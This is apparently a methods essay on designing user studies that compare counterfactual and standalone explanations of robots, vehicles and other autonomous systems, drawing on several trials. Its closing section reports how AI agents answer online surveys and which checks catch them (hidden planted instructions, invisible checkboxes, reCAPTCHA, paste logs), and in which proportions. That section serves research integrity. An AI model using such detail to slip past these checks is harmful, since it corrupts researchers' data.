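The first step is to name the question users are likely to ask. In Merhout and Inclezan's example, someone asks why a vehicle drove down road A. They read this as "instead of taking a different route" and answer it by working out the other route's drawbacks, such as extra time. This question calls for a changed-action counterfactual. Someone who wants the system to behave differently next time needs to know what to change, which a changed-circumstance counterfactual can show.

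Some evidence suggests that changed-circumstance counterfactuals do best when people can act on them. Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang (2025), in *From Facts to Foils*, showed 17 people six puzzling events in automated rooms, such as a speaker that stayed off. For each event, participants ranked a causal explanation, a changed-circumstance counterfactual and no explanation. Neither type of explanation ranked higher overall. Causal explanations did better under time pressure, and counterfactuals did better when people wanted to change the situation and the explanation told them how. This is only weak evidence, because the study had few participants and recruited them all through personal contacts.

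Researchers can also ask users what they want to learn from an explanation. In the second driving study, Gyevnar and colleagues let raters tick reasons for wanting one. One option was to learn why the car had not made some other decision, and another was to learn what it would have done if something had been different. These correspond closely to the two kinds of counterfactual. The paper does not analyse the answers, but they are in the dataset, so an analyst could check whether people gave higher ratings to the kind that matched their reasons. Researchers could also reuse the question in a pilot study.

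The purpose of the trial also matters. Winikoff reports that *Towards Accountability*, a driving study by Omeiza, Webb and colleagues, found no significant difference in understanding between people given contrastive explanations and people given plain "why" explanations. But the contrastive group was significantly better at assigning accountability for a collision or near miss. A trial for accident investigators might reasonably test different explanations and measure different outcomes than a trial for passengers.

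The second step is to write the counterfactual that answers the question, and the third is to find the best standalone answer to the same question. For the pedestrian example, the pairs might look like this:

| User's question | Counterfactual | Standalone rival |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the car stop rather than drive on? | Without stopping, it would have hit the pedestrians. | It stopped to let the pedestrians cross safely. |
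| What would have kept the car moving? | Without the pedestrians, it would not have stopped. | It stopped because pedestrians were crossing. |

When the question has a foil, it must be one that users have in mind. Winikoff tested contrastive explanations of a pancake-making robot, and in one situation the foil was tossing the pancake instead of using a spatula. The explanation left out the fact that the pancake was ready to flip, because that was true of both methods. People preferred the full explanation, and Winikoff suspects that tossing had not occurred to them.

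A weak standalone explanation makes any counterfactual tested against it look good. In the trial by Trapp and colleagues, when the speaker stayed off, the causal explanation was that "no rule was executed", which gives a listener almost no information. The counterfactual was that the speaker would be on if there were no meeting. If people preferred the counterfactual, it might only be because it mentioned the meeting, which a standalone explanation could also have done.

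One way to avoid this is to draft several rival explanations and test them in a pilot. Gyevnar and colleagues suggest a grid with users' questions as rows and types of explanation as columns, and an explanation written for every cell. Another way is to collect explanations from people and keep the highest rated, as in the CEMA trial. For an autonomous system, at least one rival should state a purpose, because perceived purpose strongly predicted ratings.

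The purpose an explanation gives has to be the system's real one. The people who wrote the driving explanations were guessing from an animation, so the ratings of those explanations measure how right they sound rather than whether they are true. Gyevnar and colleagues also warn that after an accident, a company could describe the car as having goals to make it seem responsible and draw attention away from its designers. A wrong guess or a misleading description of this kind would not lower an explanation's rating.

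### The case for a plain answer, or none

Some researchers will prefer a plain standalone answer as the comparator, with good reason. A changed-action counterfactual and a carefully chosen statement of purpose differ in information, wording and structure, so if the counterfactual loses, nobody can tell which difference was responsible. Removing the alternative from the counterfactual gives a cleaner test of what the alternative adds. The shortened answer may also match what the system tells its users now.

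The right comparator depends on the claim being tested. Comparing a counterfactual with a plain standalone explanation can support the claim that adding an alternative helps, but not the claim that designers should use counterfactuals, because a better standalone explanation might help more. Testing the second claim requires a strong standalone explanation as a comparator, and ideally the plain one too.

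There is also a case for a group that receives no explanation. Winikoff randomly assigned people to full explanations, contrastive explanations or none, and analysed 104 responses after excluding careless and inconsistent ones. Each person saw three situations with the pancake robot and three with a search-and-rescue drone. Contrastive explanations produced significantly more trust than full ones for both systems. On a five-point scale, the medians were:

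| Explanation | Pancake robot | Rescue drone |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 3.5 | 3.67 |
| None | 3.33 | 3.5 |
| Full | 3.0 | 3.17 |

Neither contrastive nor full explanations differed significantly from no explanation. Without the group that saw no explanation, the gap between the two types would have looked like a clear gain from contrastive explanations, but part of it may be harm done by the full ones. In two of the six situations, though, people who saw a full explanation were significantly less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who saw none. Winikoff suggests that long or complicated explanations can undermine confidence.

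A no-explanation group restricts what a trial can measure. People cannot rate the usefulness of an explanation they never received, so the outcome must be something every group can report, such as trust in the system or a prediction of its next action. Asking people whether they want an explanation cannot replace a no-explanation group. Participants in the study by Trapp and colleagues generally ranked "no explanation" last, but this preference does not show whether the explanations helped them.

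Whether more trust is a good outcome depends on how reliable the system is. Winikoff describes the two systems as trustworthy, so more trust counted as a success. If a system sometimes makes mistakes, an explanation that reveals them should lower trust, and participants without explanations may trust the system more only because they have not noticed the mistakes.

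## Writing pairs of explanations that differ only in type

Researchers have to write the counterfactual and standalone explanations so that they differ, as far as possible, only in type. Otherwise people may prefer one for reasons unrelated to counterfactuals. The explanations in the 2022 robot trial differed in many other ways. Those in Winikoff's 2026 study were better matched, but still far from identical.

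### What to hold constant

The two explanations should concern the same situation and action and answer the same question. They should also disclose the same facts, be about the same length, and show the system doing equally well. People may rate a robot that quotes a 100% chance of success higher than one that quotes 55%, whatever they think of the explanation.

Celar and Byrne (2023), in *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, nearly matched all of these. In one of their tasks, an app judged whether people were over the alcohol limit for driving. It explained that Elliot was under the limit "because he drank on a full stomach", or that he would have been over it "if he had drunk on an empty stomach". The app treats a stomach as either full or empty, so people can infer the content of either explanation from the other. In the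 first experiment, 177 people still judged the changed-circumstance counterfactuals more helpful on average. People can therefore prefer one type of explanation even when the pair is closely matched, at least for this kind of counterfactual.

Explanations that include quantities are harder to match. *Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) used a similar app. Its causal explanation was that John was over the limit because he drank five units. Its counterfactual explanation was that he would have been under the limit if he had drunk three units instead of five. Readers can learn only from the counterfactual that John's limit lies between three and five units.

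A changed-action counterfactual has to mention another action, which usually adds a fact. A standalone explanation can sometimes convey the same fact by stating the action's purpose. For example, "Without stopping, the car would have hit the pedestrians" and "The car stopped to avoid hitting the pedestrians" give almost the same information and are nine and eight words long. This approach doesn't work for the robot's percentages.

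### How the robot trial's explanations differed

Cruz and colleagues worded each answer twice, once with Q-values and once with percentages, so comparing the two wordings holds the situation, action and question constant, but comparing standalone answers with changed-action answers does not. The table covers the probability-based versions for the island, simulated navigation, sorting arm and real Nao settings, in that order.

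| | Standalone | Changed-action |
|---|---|---|
| Action explained | East; right; right; straight | South; straight; grab an object; left |
| Question | "Why did you…?" | "Why did you not…?" |
| Percentages quoted | One | Two |
| Length | 13 to 18 words | 23 to 26 words |
| Chance quoted for the action taken | 65.6%; 89.7%; 55.1%; 100% | 73.6%; 100%; 60.8%; 95.8% |

The changed-action answers quoted a better chance for the chosen action in three of the four settings. On average, the quoted chance was about five percentage points higher (82.6% against 77.6%). If non-experts' ratings rise by 0.05 points for each extra percentage point, this difference would account for about 0.25 of the 0.63 points by which they preferred changed-action answers. The published figures don't show how much ratings actually rise with the quoted chance.

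Two of the standalone answers were also for moves that were not the robot's best. The simulated humanoid went right with an 89.7% chance of reaching the table, but in the Nao's version of the same task, going left from the same starting position had a 95.8% chance. The arm moved right (55.1%) when it could have grabbed an object from the same position (60.8%). A participant who saw both of the arm's answers with percentages could work out that moving right had been a mistake. All four changed-action answers explained a move that was better than its foil.

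This rules out the simplest fix, adding an alternative to the existing standalone answers. The humanoid would have to say that it moved right because that gave 89.7%, while moving left would have given 95.8%, which is a reason against moving right.

The trial contains one accidental near-match. The simulated humanoid and the Nao each moved straight ahead from one step away, and each quoted a 100% chance of reaching the table. The Nao gave a standalone answer, while the humanoid gave a changed-action answer, adding that moving right had a 0% chance. The t-score against the midpoint of the scale was 24.8 for the changed-action answer and 8.3 for the standalone one. If about half of the 183 participants saw each, the average ratings were roughly 2.6 and 0.9 standard deviations above the midpoint. Participants must have rated the changed-action answer higher, agreed about it more closely, or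 both.

This is the trial's best evidence that mentioning the alternative helped, because both explanations gave equally good news about the chosen action. The comparison is still imperfect because the Nao appeared on video and later in the survey, the questions differed, and the t-scores cover all participants rather than only non-experts. The technical versions of the same two answers had almost identical t-scores (−5.2 and −5.0), so any benefit did not extend to explanations that used Q-values.

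### One pair rewritten

The Nao's move to the left is a good one to rewrite, because left was the better route. In the new version, everyone watches the robot go left and reads its estimates for the two routes, 95.8% for left and 89.7% for right. (These are the published figures, which a new trial should recompute.) Everyone then reads the question "Why did you move left?" and one of two answers:

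- Standalone: "I moved left because that gives a 95.8% chance of reaching the table, which is the goal of this task."
- Changed-action counterfactual: "I moved left because that gives a 95.8% chance of reaching the table, while moving right would have given 89.7%."

Both answers have 20 words, give the same chance for the chosen action and contain only information participants have already read. They differ only in their endings, where one repeats the goal and the other mentions the action not taken.

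This control makes the trial somewhat less realistic. Few users see a robot's estimates in advance, and a changed-action counterfactual may be useful precisely because it supplies the second number. This could matter most for Q-values. A non-expert learns little from 0.744 alone, but can at least see that it is larger than 0.621. That may be why adding an alternative raised non-experts' ratings more with Q-values than with percentages.

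Researchers can separate the two effects by testing the pair twice, once with the estimates shown and once with them hidden. If people prefer the counterfactual only when the estimates are hidden, they value the extra fact. If they prefer it either way, they also value having the comparison made for them.

### How a foil filters an agent's reasons

Winikoff studied explanations made of reasons rather than numbers, where naming a foil removes content instead of adding it. His agents follow a tree-shaped plan, with the overall goal at the top, alternative ways of reaching it below, and single actions at the ends of the branches. The software explains an action by collecting the goals it serves, the conditions that allowed it or ruled out other options, and the agent's preferences among the options that remained.

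The coffee agent has three ways to get coffee: the staff kitchen, the office of a colleague called Ann, and a shop. When someone asks why it fetched its own staff card, the software finds six reasons:

- It wants kitchen coffee.
- It has its own card.
- A staff card is available.
- Ann is not in her office.
- It prefers using its own card to using a colleague's.
- It prefers kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

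If the questioner asks why the agent did not get a colleague's card instead, the software finds the point in the tree where the two actions branch apart. Either card would have led to kitchen coffee, so the software leaves out the agent's reasons for wanting kitchen coffee. The two remaining reasons are that the agent has its own card and that it prefers to use it.

How many reasons a counterfactual explanation can leave out depends on the foil. If the questioner asks why the agent did not go to the shop, Winikoff's rules keep all six reasons, because the branches for the shop and the staff card split at the top of the tree. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* quotes Lipton's remark that a sensible contrastive question needs a fact and a foil with largely similar histories, so that the differences stand out.

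When the questioner names no foil, the software checks every action the agent could have taken instead and keeps any reason that matters for at least one of them. For the coffee agent, it again keeps all six reasons, because the shop is one of the alternatives.

To measure how much a foil usually shortens an explanation, Winikoff generated 1,000 random trees and compared the full and contrastive explanations for every action and every valid foil. Once the full explanation had more than about ten reasons, the typical contrastive one stopped getting longer. A foil therefore shortens explanations more as the agent's plans become more complicated.

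### The pancake robot and the rescue drone

Winikoff used explanations of this kind in the trial with the pancake robot and the rescue drone. Judging from the published averages, 35 people saw full explanations, 34 saw contrastive ones and 35 saw none, after exclusions. Each participant read a description of the situation and the action, then the explanation if their group had one. At the end, all 104 saw the full and contrastive explanations side by side and said which they preferred.

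| Situation | Action | Reason in the contrastive answer | Preferred overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Robot takes ingredients from the cupboard | All the ingredients are at home | Contrastive |
| 2 | Robot mixes by hand | It has no mixer | Contrastive |
| 3 | Robot flips the pancake with a spatula | It has a spatula | Full |
| 4 | Drone flies towards a charging station | It was not at the station, so could not charge | Full |
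| 5 | Drone hands over supplies | It is with the responder and holding undelivered supplies | Neither |
| 6 | Drone flies to the depot | It has no supplies and is not at the depot | Neither |

People had clear preferences in the first four situations (p < 0.004 for each). In the fifth, they leaned towards the contrastive answer, but chance could easily explain this (p = 0.29). In the sixth, they split into two groups (p = 0.81). The full explanation always came first on the page, which may have influenced some choices but cannot explain why the preference reversed between situations.

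Compared with people who saw full answers, people who saw contrastive answers did not rate the answers' quality differently in any situation, or judge the level of detail differently. They did trust both systems more (p = 0.009 for the robot and 0.042 for the drone). They also felt they understood the system better in situation 2, and were more confident that it had acted correctly in situations 1 and 2. These isolated results deserve less weight because Winikoff ran dozens of tests. Neither type of explanation was clearly better than none.

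The pairs are better matched than those in the robot trial, because both explanations concern the same action in the same situation. However, four of the six contrastive answers contain no foil, so an answer like "I did this because I have a spatula" is just a short standalone explanation. The other two, in situations 4 and 5, include an alternative but not what would have followed from it. The study therefore shows what happens when designers use a foil to shorten a list of reasons, but it offers little evidence about counterfactual statements.

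The quality of the writing differed too. For situation 1, the full explanation is 36 words long and the contrastive one is 10. The full one includes both "I have not collected everything I need" and "I want to collect everything I need". In situations 5 and 6, the full explanation describes the drone's task as guiding the responder, but the drone had agreed to deliver supplies. People may have trusted the systems less because their full explanations were clumsy or wrong.

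### When readers have a different foil in mind

The spatula answer, which omits that the pancake was ready, makes sense only to someone wondering why the robot did not toss the pancake. Someone wondering why the robot flipped it at that moment has a different foil, leaving it in the pan, and needs the fact that the software removed. Participants saw no question from which they could work out which foil the answer assumed.

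Situation 4 looks like another mismatch, though Winikoff does not discuss it as one. The drone had accepted a request to guide a responder, then flew towards a charging station. The natural question is why it did not go to the responder, and the answer is that its battery was low. The contrastive explanation left out the low battery and instead covered why the drone had not simply started charging, which was that it had not yet reached the station. This situation produced the strongest evidence that people preferred the full explanation.

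*Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (2021) warns that readers may assume a different foil from the one an explanation uses, and argues that stating the foil makes explanations easier to understand. The drone's answer stated its foil, which tells readers which question it addresses but does not help those who were asking a different one.

### Ways to choose the foil

Winikoff recommends letting users name the foil themselves. In a live system, this is the surest way to answer their question, but in a trial it has drawbacks, which *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* illustrates. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues asked 628 people to choose the best of seven exercises for fictional characters. An AI then helped most of them with 14 such choices. In one example, it suggested pilates for a woman who wanted both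 strength and flexibility.

A standalone explanation listed everything in favour of the AI's choice. A contrastive one compared it with a foil, such as resistance training, and covered only the points on which the two differed. The foil was the participant's own first answer, a random exercise, or the likeliest wrong answer according to a model trained on other people's choices. Participants then made five more choices without help:

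| Help received earlier | Correct choices afterwards, adjusted for earlier skill |
|---|---|
| Contrastive, predicted foil | 47% |
| Contrastive, participant's own answer as foil | 43% |
| Contrastive, random foil | 41% |
| Standalone | 39% |
| None | 32% |

People who saw predicted foils did significantly better than those who saw standalone explanations (p = 0.02). Using people's own answers guaranteed the right foil but had no significant advantage over standalone explanations. It also left people feeling less competent and less connected to the AI than either of the other contrastive versions did.

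One reason may be that this group had to answer before getting help, and then read why the AI's choice was better. When their answer matched the AI's, there was no foil, so they saw a standalone explanation. A trial that asks participants for a foil should therefore ask the standalone group the same question at the same point. Otherwise the groups differ in procedure as well as in type of explanation.

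The advantage of predicted over random foils was less certain (p = 0.09). Buçinca and colleagues point out that even a random exercise met some of the character's needs, so it was still worth considering. A random medical treatment often would not be worth considering.

An explanation can also contrast the chosen action with the system's second-best action, as Amitai and colleagues did for their simulated car. Software can find this action without consulting anyone, and it is always a real alternative, but a person might not have considered it. Buçinca and colleagues make a similar objection to methods that pick the closest alternative in the model. The second-best action may also be almost as good as the best, as with the opening moves in Space Invaders, so there is little difference to explain.

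The easiest method is for designers to guess the foil, the action people expected instead, which also lets every participant see the same wording. The guess can be wrong, as the spatula case shows. A small pilot can reduce this risk by showing people the situation and the action without an explanation, then asking what they had expected the system to do instead. If most of them name the same action, it is a good foil. If their answers vary widely, or most people expected what the system did, the situation probably has no natural foil and may not suit a changed-action counterfactual.

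### Whether to match the length

Giving both explanations the same length can seem unfair to contrastive explanations, which are meant largely to be short. *Ontological foundations for contrastive explanatory narration of robot plans* (2025) describes a program that tells users only how two plans differ, partly so that the explanation takes less time. Padding such an explanation to the length of a full one would remove part of what the researchers wanted to test.

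*Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026) makes the same argument for explanations that are longer by nature. Some of its explanations need extra words to describe a benefit or other people's choices. The study counts those words as part of the treatment and does not adjust for them in its main analysis. A separate check found no clear sign that length predicted people's choices.

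*Explainable Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems* (2025) reports a trial in which people preferred shorter explanations of scheduling decisions to longer ones, and more strongly when the difference in length was larger. In the driving study by Gyevnar and colleagues, raters preferred longer explanations. Length can evidently raise or lower ratings, so researchers cannot attribute a trial's result to the foil if the explanations also differ in length.

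Adding a third explanation solves most of this. In the pancake example, researchers could add a short standalone answer that gives one of the full explanation's reasons, chosen without a foil, such as "I did this because I want to make pancakes". Both short answers can keep their natural length. If people like the new answer as much as the contrastive one, brevity is probably enough to explain the preference. If they like the contrastive answer better, using the foil led to a more useful reason.

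With the robot's percentages, the standalone answer is shorter, and padding it to match the counterfactual could make it worse. *JudgmentBench* (2026), a study of how people judge the quality of written work, regenerated weaker texts to make them longer than the better ones. It cautions that rewriting a text to reach a word count may also change its quality. The Nao's padding, "which is the goal of this task", is harmless, but some readers may find it pointless. A careful trial would also include the unpadded answer.

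### A checklist for each pair

- Both explanations concern the same action in the same situation, and participants can see the question they answer.
- The system's own figures support the action, so that naming the alternative does not expose a mistake. (A trial about mistakes is an exception.)
- Both quote the same chance of success for the action taken.
- Any other fact in one explanation also appears in the other, or in the background that everyone reads. If not, the researchers treat the extra fact as part of what they are testing.
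- People in a pilot named the foil without prompting.
- Both explanations are true, grammatical and free of repetition.
- Their lengths match, or a third explanation shows how much length matters.
- A colleague who does not know the hypothesis has read both and listed every difference, and the researchers can account for each one.

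## Choosing raters and deciding who sees which explanation

Raters should resemble the people who will eventually receive the explanations, because people with different backgrounds may want different explanations from the same robot. The 2022 robot trial provides tentative evidence for this, since non-experts rated changed-action counterfactuals slightly above standalone explanations and experts did the reverse.

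### What a self-rating of expertise shows

The 22 experts in that trial were Mechanical Turk workers who had rated themselves 8 or more out of 10. Nobody tested them, and Cruz and colleagues do not report how many had professional experience in machine learning.

The self-rated experts' ratings are one reason to doubt their expertise. Someone who understands reinforcement learning should find a Q-value more useful beside the value of another action, but this group gave both versions about 7.3 out of 10, with and without that comparison. Their averages were above 7 for every type of explanation, as one would expect from people who pick high numbers on any scale, including the one for their own expertise. Genuine experts could also have given these ratings, perhaps because they value an answer that quotes the number the agent actually uses, and the data cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

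Claims of experience can also be a sign of bad data. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, surveyed 250 people about drones on Mechanical Turk and its rival Prolific, and looked for signs that they had used a chatbot to answer. Suspected chatbot users were significantly more likely than the others to say they had flown a drone. Chatbots probably don't explain the claims of experience in the robot trial, which came out a month before ChatGPT, but careless clicking was common on Mechanical Turk long before then.

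A few knowledge questions would help, such as what happens to an agent's Q-values if every reward in the task doubles (they double too). Researchers could also use everyone's answers. The robot trial's comparison leaves out the 42% who rated themselves between 3 and 7. If expertise reverses the preference, these people should fall in between, and Cruz and colleagues could check this in their data.

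"Non-expert" also covers a wide range of people. In Winikoff's sample from Prolific, 66 of the 104 people had some programming experience and 72 were under 35. For *What Would I Do If...?*, Love, Andriella and Alenyà put a robot in the entrance hall of a university building and tested people who walked up to it, most of whom were probably science and engineering students. Neither sample is very representative of hospital patients or of older people who may share a home with a robot.

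### Four deck officers and a collision-avoidance system

Some explanations are meant for experts in the task rather than in machine learning. Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026), in *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, studied people supervising a ship's automatic collision-avoidance system, which proposes a manoeuvre for an officer to approve or override. Their four participants all held, or had held, management-level deck officer certificates, which are much better evidence of expertise than self-ratings.

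The system scores possible routes on seven costs, including the risk of collision, breaches of the international collision rules and departures from the planned course, and proposes the route with the lowest total. The explanations are changed-action counterfactuals that compare this route with two foils: staying on the original course and an alternative such as turning to port. For each foil, the software finds the cost that the proposed route reduces most and expresses it in a navigator's terms, such as how close the ship would pass to another vessel.

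Each officer watched videos of four encounters, which they could pause and rewind, and then accepted or declined the proposal for each one. All four officers accepted the proposals in the two encounters with a single other vessel. Three accepted when two vessels crossed the ship's path, but only one did when two approached head-on. The other three wanted to contact the approaching ships and take a different route, which would have broken a collision rule.

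The officers then answered six questions on a scale from 0 to 10. They rated the explanations favourably for supervising the system and understanding its reasoning, and they liked having an alternative to compare. They were less sure that the explanations contained enough information for a decision, and their answers about reacting quickly suggested that the explanations added to their workload. One officer paid little attention to the explanations in the first encounter because the route on the screen was clear enough. Another thought that when several ships were involved, the explanations would be useful and could even shorten reaction times.

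Jose and colleagues conclude that contrastive explanations are "an effective and satisfactory method" of supporting supervision, which is too strong for this evidence. No officer saw a standalone explanation or worked without explanations, so the ratings do not show that any benefit came from comparing the routes. The researchers also introduced contrastive explanations before the first video and then asked about them by name. They acknowledge that novelty may have raised the ratings.

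The officers' comments are more useful than their scores. One pointed out that ships rarely slow down to avoid a collision, which makes reduced speed a poor foil. Three wanted to choose the alternative themselves. Crowd workers could not have made the point about speed, so it is useful to consult a few specialists when choosing situations and foils before a larger trial. But when specialists are also the intended users, the larger trial needs them too. They are scarce, so each should rate as many explanations as practical.

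### One type of explanation each, or both

A between-subjects trial needs more participants than a within-subjects trial to detect the same preference, because some people give higher ratings than others overall. Suppose one participant would rate a standalone explanation 8 and a counterfactual one 9, while another would rate them 3 and 4. In a within-subjects trial, both participants rate both explanations, and the ratings show that each prefers the counterfactual by one point. In a between-subjects trial, each participant rates only one. If the first is assigned the standalone explanation and the second the counterfactual, the standalone explanation wrongly appears better, by 8 to 4. Random assignment evens out these differences in large groups.

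Amitai and colleagues ran the same comparison between subjects and within subjects. Participants judged what a simulated car prioritised more, such as speed or changing lanes. The aids were videos of what the car's second-best action would have led to, bar charts of the car's expected rewards, or both. The researchers analysed 115 people in the between-subjects study, including a group with neither aid, and 49 in the within-subjects study. The results were very similar. People with both aids got 64% of the answers right in one study and 63% in the other, and the scores for each aid alone differed by no more than three percentage points between studies.

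A within-subjects design risks carry-over, where one explanation affects how people judge the next. The 49-person study always showed the combined aid last because it made more sense after people had seen its parts, so practice could have raised its score. The between-subjects study found the same advantage without that problem, which is a good reason to use both designs.

Carry-over may have affected the robot trial's largest result, the gap of more than five points between non-experts' ratings of percentages and Q-values. Because the wording varied at random from move to move, nearly everyone saw a mixture (the chance of getting the same wording every time is 1 in 128). A Q-value probably looks even less useful to someone who has just read a plain percentage. Cruz and colleagues could check whether the gap is as large in each person's first rating, which is free of this effect.

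Showing raters a mixture of standalone and counterfactual explanations could distort ratings in either direction. After several answers that mention an alternative, a standalone answer may seem incomplete, or raters may have learned to supply the alternative themselves and so not miss it.

People who see both types may also guess what the researchers are comparing and give the answer they think is wanted. Guessing is much harder when each person sees only one type. But those participants have nothing to compare it with, and may rate a mediocre explanation 7 out of 10 because they have never seen a better one.

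Winikoff's trial combined the designs. Participants compared the explanations side by side only after all six situations, so the comparison could not influence their earlier ratings. The earlier part could still influence the comparison, since two of the groups had each seen only one type of explanation until then. The group that had seen no explanations did not have this prior exposure, so it would be useful to see its preferences separately.

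### A plan for eight situations

The robot trial used different moves for the two types of explanation, so the effect of the moves was mixed up with the effect of the types. Counterbalancing fixes this because half the participants see each situation with one type and the rest see it with the other.

Two lists are enough for two types and eight situations. S is a standalone explanation and C is a counterfactual one:

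| Situation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List A | S | C | C | S | S | C | C | S |
| List B | C | S | S | C | C | S | S | C |

The researchers randomly assign half the participants to each list. Everyone rates four explanations of each type and never sees the same situation twice. If each consecutive pair of situations (1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on) shares a setting, everyone also sees both types in every setting.

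For example, suppose people rate situations 2, 3, 6 and 7 one point higher than the others whatever the explanation, and a counterfactual adds half a point. People with list A will rate counterfactuals 1.5 points higher than standalone explanations, because list A pairs counterfactuals with the higher-rated situations. People with list B will rate them 0.5 points lower. The average of these differences is 0.5 points, which is the true effect, whereas a trial with only list A would have given an estimate of 1.5 points.

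Ideally, each person should see the situations in a separate random order. If the situations must go from simple to difficult, as in the robot trial, the order in the table still protects against the effects of steadily growing boredom or fatigue, because each type has an average position of 4.5. The analysis should give the two lists equal weight even if more people finish one of them.

The plan keeps the wording constant but requires sixteen explanations instead of eight, and each pair has to pass the matching checks. Researchers who want to test Q-values as well as percentages can avoid a contrast between the two by showing each person only one, which makes four groups.

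Counterbalancing spreads carry-over evenly between the types but does not remove it. Researchers can check for carry-over by analysing only responses to the first explanation each person saw. If the preference is much weaker in those responses, it probably depends on having seen both types. Some trials can't use a within-subjects design. Love and colleagues' participants were on their way somewhere else, so the researchers gave each of them one explanation and one question.

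### Whom to leave out, and when to decide

Many people who start a trial do not reach the analysis:

| Trial | Took part | Analysed | Lost | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruz and colleagues | 228 | 183 | 20% | Finished in under five minutes |
| Winikoff | 161 | 104 | 35% | Failed attention questions (30 people) or gave inconsistent answers about trust (27) |
| Amitai and colleagues, between-subjects study | 147 | 115 | 22% | Failed an attention question or finished unusually fast |
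| Love and colleagues | 115 | 92 | 20% | Had already interacted with the robot |

Love and colleagues had the cleanest rule. Before showing people an explanation, their robot asked whether they had already met it, so their answers could not depend on which explanation they saw.

Speed is harder to screen for because the cutoff is arbitrary. Cruz and colleagues appear to have chosen their five-minute cutoff after seeing the completion times. It is reasonable, since five minutes allows less than 40 seconds for each of eight moves, but they do not report the ratings with the 45 fast finishers included. Amitai and colleagues dropped people whose times were more than two standard deviations below the mean. The people Cruz and colleagues kept took 12 minutes on average, with an SD of 5, so Amitai and colleagues' rule would have excluded only those who finished in about two minutes or less.

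Both rules are defensible, but they would produce different samples. Researchers who can see the results under each may choose the rule whose results they prefer, perhaps without realising it. Each extra rule they try also makes it more likely that a significant result will appear by chance. They can prevent both problems by publicly registering their rule before they collect data.

Exclusions can also undo random assignment. If one type of explanation is so tedious that more people rush through it, a rule that excludes people for answering too fast will remove more people from that group and leave the patient ones. Researchers should therefore report the losses for each group. Winikoff's three groups ended up almost equal in size, so the losses must have been roughly even, but the rules may still have removed different kinds of people from each group.

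This matters for the 27 people Winikoff dropped for inconsistent answers, about a fifth of those who had passed the attention questions. Participants rated their trust with a single question after each situation, and with a longer questionnaire after the last situation for each system. Winikoff converted both measures to a score out of 10 and dropped anyone whose two scores for either system differed by 2 or more points, which is roughly one step on a five-point scale.

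The longer questionnaire was also the outcome measure for the trial's main result, that contrastive explanations produced more trust than full ones. Someone might trust the pancake robot at first, then lose confidence after reading a clumsy full explanation in the third situation. Their early answers would be high and their final questionnaire low, so the rule would remove them for reacting as Winikoff predicted. Other exclusions may have pushed the result the other way. The published figures don't show the net effect, but an analysis of all 131 attentive participants would.

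A safer test of consistency is to ask about something the explanations cannot change, such as people's age, at the beginning and again at the end. Dropping people who give every explanation the same rating also calls for caution. Some of them are not reading, but others have no preference, and removing them makes the average preference look stronger.

### Language models among the raters

Attention questions and limits on answering speed are meant to catch careless people. But language models can give attentive-looking answers at a normal pace, whether a participant pastes questions into a chatbot or an AI agent completes the whole survey. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* (2026) argues that researchers can no longer treat careful, coherent answers as a sign of good data.

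How often participants use AI to answer surveys depends heavily on the platform. In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin ran the same five-minute survey on Prolific and Mechanical Turk. They flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 84% on Mechanical Turk for repeatedly pasting in outside text or admitting to using AI. They could not confirm their suspicions, and they found no sign of autonomous agents.

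Estimates for agents vary more. Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, looked for agents on 12 platforms. According to *AI Chatbot Integrity, AAPOR 2026 and AI Day for Federal Statistics* (2026), they judged that agents had probably completed fewer than 1% of about 4,800 surveys, with Mechanical Turk an outlier at about 16%. Gordon works for Prolific, which has a commercial interest in the answer. Chen, Urminsky and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, found that 6% to 41% of participants failed their tests for AI, depending on the platform. Only 2.4% of people tested in person failed, but hurried people online might fail more often, so some of the online participants who failed may be human.

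No single check is enough. Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, had nine agents complete a survey 40 times each:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Cloudflare, a commercial service that detects automated traffic | Caught none of the agents |
| Log of attempts to paste text | Caught two agents every time and the rest never |
| reCAPTCHA, which scores how human a visitor seems | Caught two agents every time, four sometimes and three never |
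| Hidden instruction to insert planted text | In its most effective position, caught five agents every time and the rest never |
| Invisible checkbox | Caught every agent at least once, in 3% to 100% of its runs |

These tests date from January and February 2026, and newer agents may do better. Three of the nine used free models on the researchers' own computer, so their only running cost was electricity.

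Ratings help little in spotting agents. The survey included a 0–10 question about expertise in AI, much like the one in the robot trial, and the agents' answers were close to people's. Their written answers, including their reasons for that rating, differed much more from people's. But this comparison was between whole groups, not individual respondents. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, found that software for detecting AI-written text catches simple uses of a chatbot but does little better than chance against agents that imitate a particular respondent. They improved detection by combining several clues from each respondent's behaviour. Researchers may therefore be able to tell from written answers that a sample is contaminated, but not which respondents to remove.

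In a trial that consists mostly of ratings, the simplest danger is that participants who rate without regard to the type of explanation will dilute a true preference. A preference of 0.63 points would shrink to about 0.58 if 8% of participants rated this way, and to about 0.10 if 84% did. A language model whose ratings do depend on the explanations could add a preference of its own. Because such a model can process terms like "Q-value" easily, a sample full of these raters could make technical explanations look suitable for the public.

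Several precautions take little effort. Researchers can choose a platform with a better record, ask people at the start not to use AI, and ask at the end whether they did. When Xu and Malkin added such a request on Prolific, the share of participants they flagged fell from 8% to zero, although with 50 people in each group this could be chance. In their tests of AI agents, Google's Gemini agent refused every survey, and Anthropic's Claude agent refused every survey that asked for unaided answers.

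Recording when raters paste text is better than blocking it. When Xu and Malkin blocked pasting on Mechanical Turk, 29% of the responses were useless, such as "yes" in reply to an open question. Rejecting fast responses would not have helped in their other surveys, because suspected chatbot users took a median of 10 minutes, compared with 6 for everyone else. An ordinary comprehension question worked better, since 67% of the suspected users answered it correctly, compared with 91% of the others.

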